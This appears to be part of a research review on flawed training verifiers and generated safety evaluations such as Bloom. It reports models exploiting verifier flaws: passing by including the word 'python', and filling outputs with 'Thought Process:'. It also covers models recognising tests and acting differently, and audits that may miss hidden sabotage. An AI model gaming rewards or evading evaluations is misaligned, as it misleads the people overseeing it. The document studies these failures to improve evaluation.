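*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in this kind of training. It distinguishes random errors, which are unrelated to anything about an answer except whether it is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the answer, such as a keyword. With random errors, the learning signal is proportional to *J*, the normalized balanced accuracy from VerifierBench divided by 100. The theory predicts slower learning when *J* is positive, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative.

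The type of error matters more than this theory suggests, as four results from the review illustrate.

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions | Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test instead of 75.9% |
| False acceptance that the model learns to trigger | Any answer containing "python" passes | Accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6% |
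| False acceptance that the model doesn't learn to trigger | Weak tests accept some wrong programs | Training reward was 8.4 points too high, with almost no effect on held-out accuracy |
| False rejection | A rule rejects some correct answers | The final score was 51.8 instead of 54.5 |

The "python" result comes from a controlled experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which also varied how often the faulty rule applied. When it applied to 80% of the answers containing the word, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the rule. A wrong answer containing "python" then passes only half the time, so once the model solves most problems, its expected reward is below the average for its group, and training discourages such answers. A keyword heuristic in generated code gives the same reward every time, so it lacks this protection.

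Models can also find flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which an LLM judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

False acceptances also did more harm than false rejections in an experiment on writing code that held *J* at 0.3. The final score was 14.6 with mostly false acceptances and 16.0 with mostly false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. This is mildly reassuring about generated verifiers, which tend to be too strict on tasks where a model acts in an environment. But false rejections can also shape behaviour, as when one model learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. By the same logic, a model trained with the Django verifier that failed any repair to an `__init__.py` file would learn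 to avoid those files, even when the bug is in one.

Language models can introduce errors when they try to fix a lenient verifier. In an audit of training environments, 61.9% of the repair tests that models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution. Running each new test on the reference solution before accepting the test would have exposed the problem.

### Where the training studies disagree

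Some researchers conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while others find that noisy rewards are destructive. Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to different kinds of noise. The studies that found imperfect verifiers good enough flipped rewards at random, whereas the study that found noise destructive used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Those answers lowered the score by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

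Other differences are harder to explain. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, although *J* was still 0.4 and Qwen2.5-7B had tolerated more flipped rewards. Researchers also disagree about whether to minimise false acceptances or maximise *J*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Competing explanations include that the training method amplifies what the model already does, and that the model had already been exposed to the test. Whichever is right, a higher score after training is poor evidence that the verifier worked.

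Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. None trained a model on the kind of long agent task where generated verifiers make most of their false rejections. The studies also measure a verifier's errors against the correct answer, so their results don't distinguish between a verifier that departs from its plan and one that follows a bad plan.

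A verifier may become less accurate during training because, as the model improves, its remaining mistakes may be harder to recognise. In one study that did not involve training, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. It therefore makes sense to measure a verifier's accuracy repeatedly on the outputs of the model in training.

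### Safety evaluations generated from a description

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's tool for measuring behaviours such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. The researcher describes a behaviour, and a model interprets the description and writes scenarios that might provoke the behaviour. An agent then plays the user and simulates any tools in a conversation with the model under test. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result, the elicitation rate, is the share that score at least 7.

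Bloom generates scenarios instead of a new scoring program, so it would drift if the scenarios or the judge's scores departed from the behaviour description. According to its documentation, researchers should first generate a few samples and check that they capture the intended behaviour. The judge can also rate each conversation for faults such as an unrealistic scenario, and researchers can filter out the worst. Because this filter depends on the judge's ratings, researchers need to check the judge too.

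To check the judge, Bloom's developers scored 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 means both rank the conversations in the same order. A judge can rank conversations correctly and still be too lenient. If it scored every conversation three points lower than a person would, the correlation would be 1, but a conversation that deserved a 9 would fall below the threshold of 7. The developers therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found the best agreement at the extremes. The 40 conversations covered 12 behaviours, or three to four each, which is too few to validate the judge for any one behaviour.

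They also tested Bloom on models known to show a behaviour. They used system prompts to instruct Claude models to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering users or growing more energetic as a conversation went on. Neither the judge nor the agent running the conversations could see these instructions. For nine of the ten behaviours, Bloom gave the instructed model clearly higher scores than the ordinary one. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

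This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour that matches its description. It doesn't test the description itself, because the developers used the same text to instruct the models and to generate the evaluation. If the text left out an important form of flattery, the instructed model might not show it, the evaluation might not check for it, and the test would still succeed.

A further experiment shows how an evaluation can miss a behaviour that is present. The developers kept the scenarios and the judge the same but changed the model that ran the conversations. On the trait of growing more energetic, the instructed model and the ordinary one differed by about six points when other models ran the conversations, but by only one point when GPT-5 did. A researcher who had used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the trait was almost absent.

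The same problem limits what a score of zero can show. Suppose none of 50 independent conversations reaches the threshold. At 95% confidence, the rate at which conversations reach it is then below 5.8%. If the evaluation detects the behaviour whenever the model is prone to it, the behaviour's rate is also below 5.8%. If it detects only one case in five, the limit rises to 29%. If it can't detect the behaviour at all, no number of zeros would show how common the behaviour is.

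Detection can also fail because the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Bloom's developers often saw signs of this awareness in newer Claude models. An evaluation that catches an obvious, known case may still miss subtler ones. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-deployment audit could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly, but this is weaker evidence that the audit could catch a model that hides its sabotage. In later work on automated alignment research, Anthropic calls evaluations such as those from its auditing tool Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

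### What a generated benchmark should publish

Some of the necessary records already exist. BenchMeUp keeps its search rules, its rerun reports and a file linking each common command to its script. Bloom's developers ask researchers to cite every result with its full configuration, and Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what to report about training verifiers. The failures above suggest keeping the following records.

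| Record | Failure that makes it useful |
|---|---|
| The specification, the generated rules and plan, and all later changes to them | BenchMeUp included projects that didn't meet its specification's conditions |
| The requirement that each test or metric checks, and where the test came from | A repair task described one issue, but its tests covered three |
| Reports of reruns in a clean environment, with a snapshot of that environment | 108 of 198 items failed a rerun at first, and changes to outside software later broke some finished items |
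| Wrong solutions that try to get around the check, with their verdicts | A combined check accepted a patch that skipped the test |
| Correct solutions in several forms, with their verdicts | A script rejected 0.0441 because the reference answer was 4.41 |
| The author of each reference answer, and the results of independent attempts to reproduce it | The "most influential user" ranked about 306th |
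| The systems' raw outputs, and their scores under each version of the evaluation code | An agent's total rose from 46 tables to 66 after corrections to the benchmark |
| False acceptance and false rejection rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training | A verifier caught 68% of weaker models' wrong answers but 17% of stronger models' |
| A trusted measure of accuracy alongside the training reward | Weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points while held-out accuracy barely changed |
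| Results on a model known to show the behaviour, for the exact configuration in use | With GPT-5 running the conversations, Bloom almost missed a trait that was present |

Publishing test cases and solutions makes it more likely that future models will train on them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of tasks or solutions from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI suggests protecting published datasets with passwords and filtering training data for canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers find and exclude a dataset. A benchmark's makers could also publish the verdicts and a description of each case, and give the cases only to auditors.
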